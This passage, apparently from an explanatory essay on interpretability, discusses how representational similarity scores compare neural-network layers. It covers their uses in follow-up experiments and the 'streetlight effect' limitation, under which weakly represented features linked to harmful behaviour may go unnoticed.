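Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Computing a similarity score requires only the two networks' activations on the same inputs, without labels or retraining. After one pass over the data, a researcher can compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and see which pairs stand out.

Similarity scores are most useful when an experiment follows, as when Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues froze layers to test what they had inferred from the scores about few-shot learning. Sun and Toneva suggest that if a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one.

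Lampinen and colleagues also defend such uses. In their networks, the easy property that dominated the scores caused part of the behaviour, and the networks that looked alike shared some of their computation. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the strongest signals and overlook weaker ones that matter as much. This is a serious limitation for safety, since a model may represent the feature behind a harmful behaviour only weakly. Two models could then have nearly identical scores even if only one has that feature.
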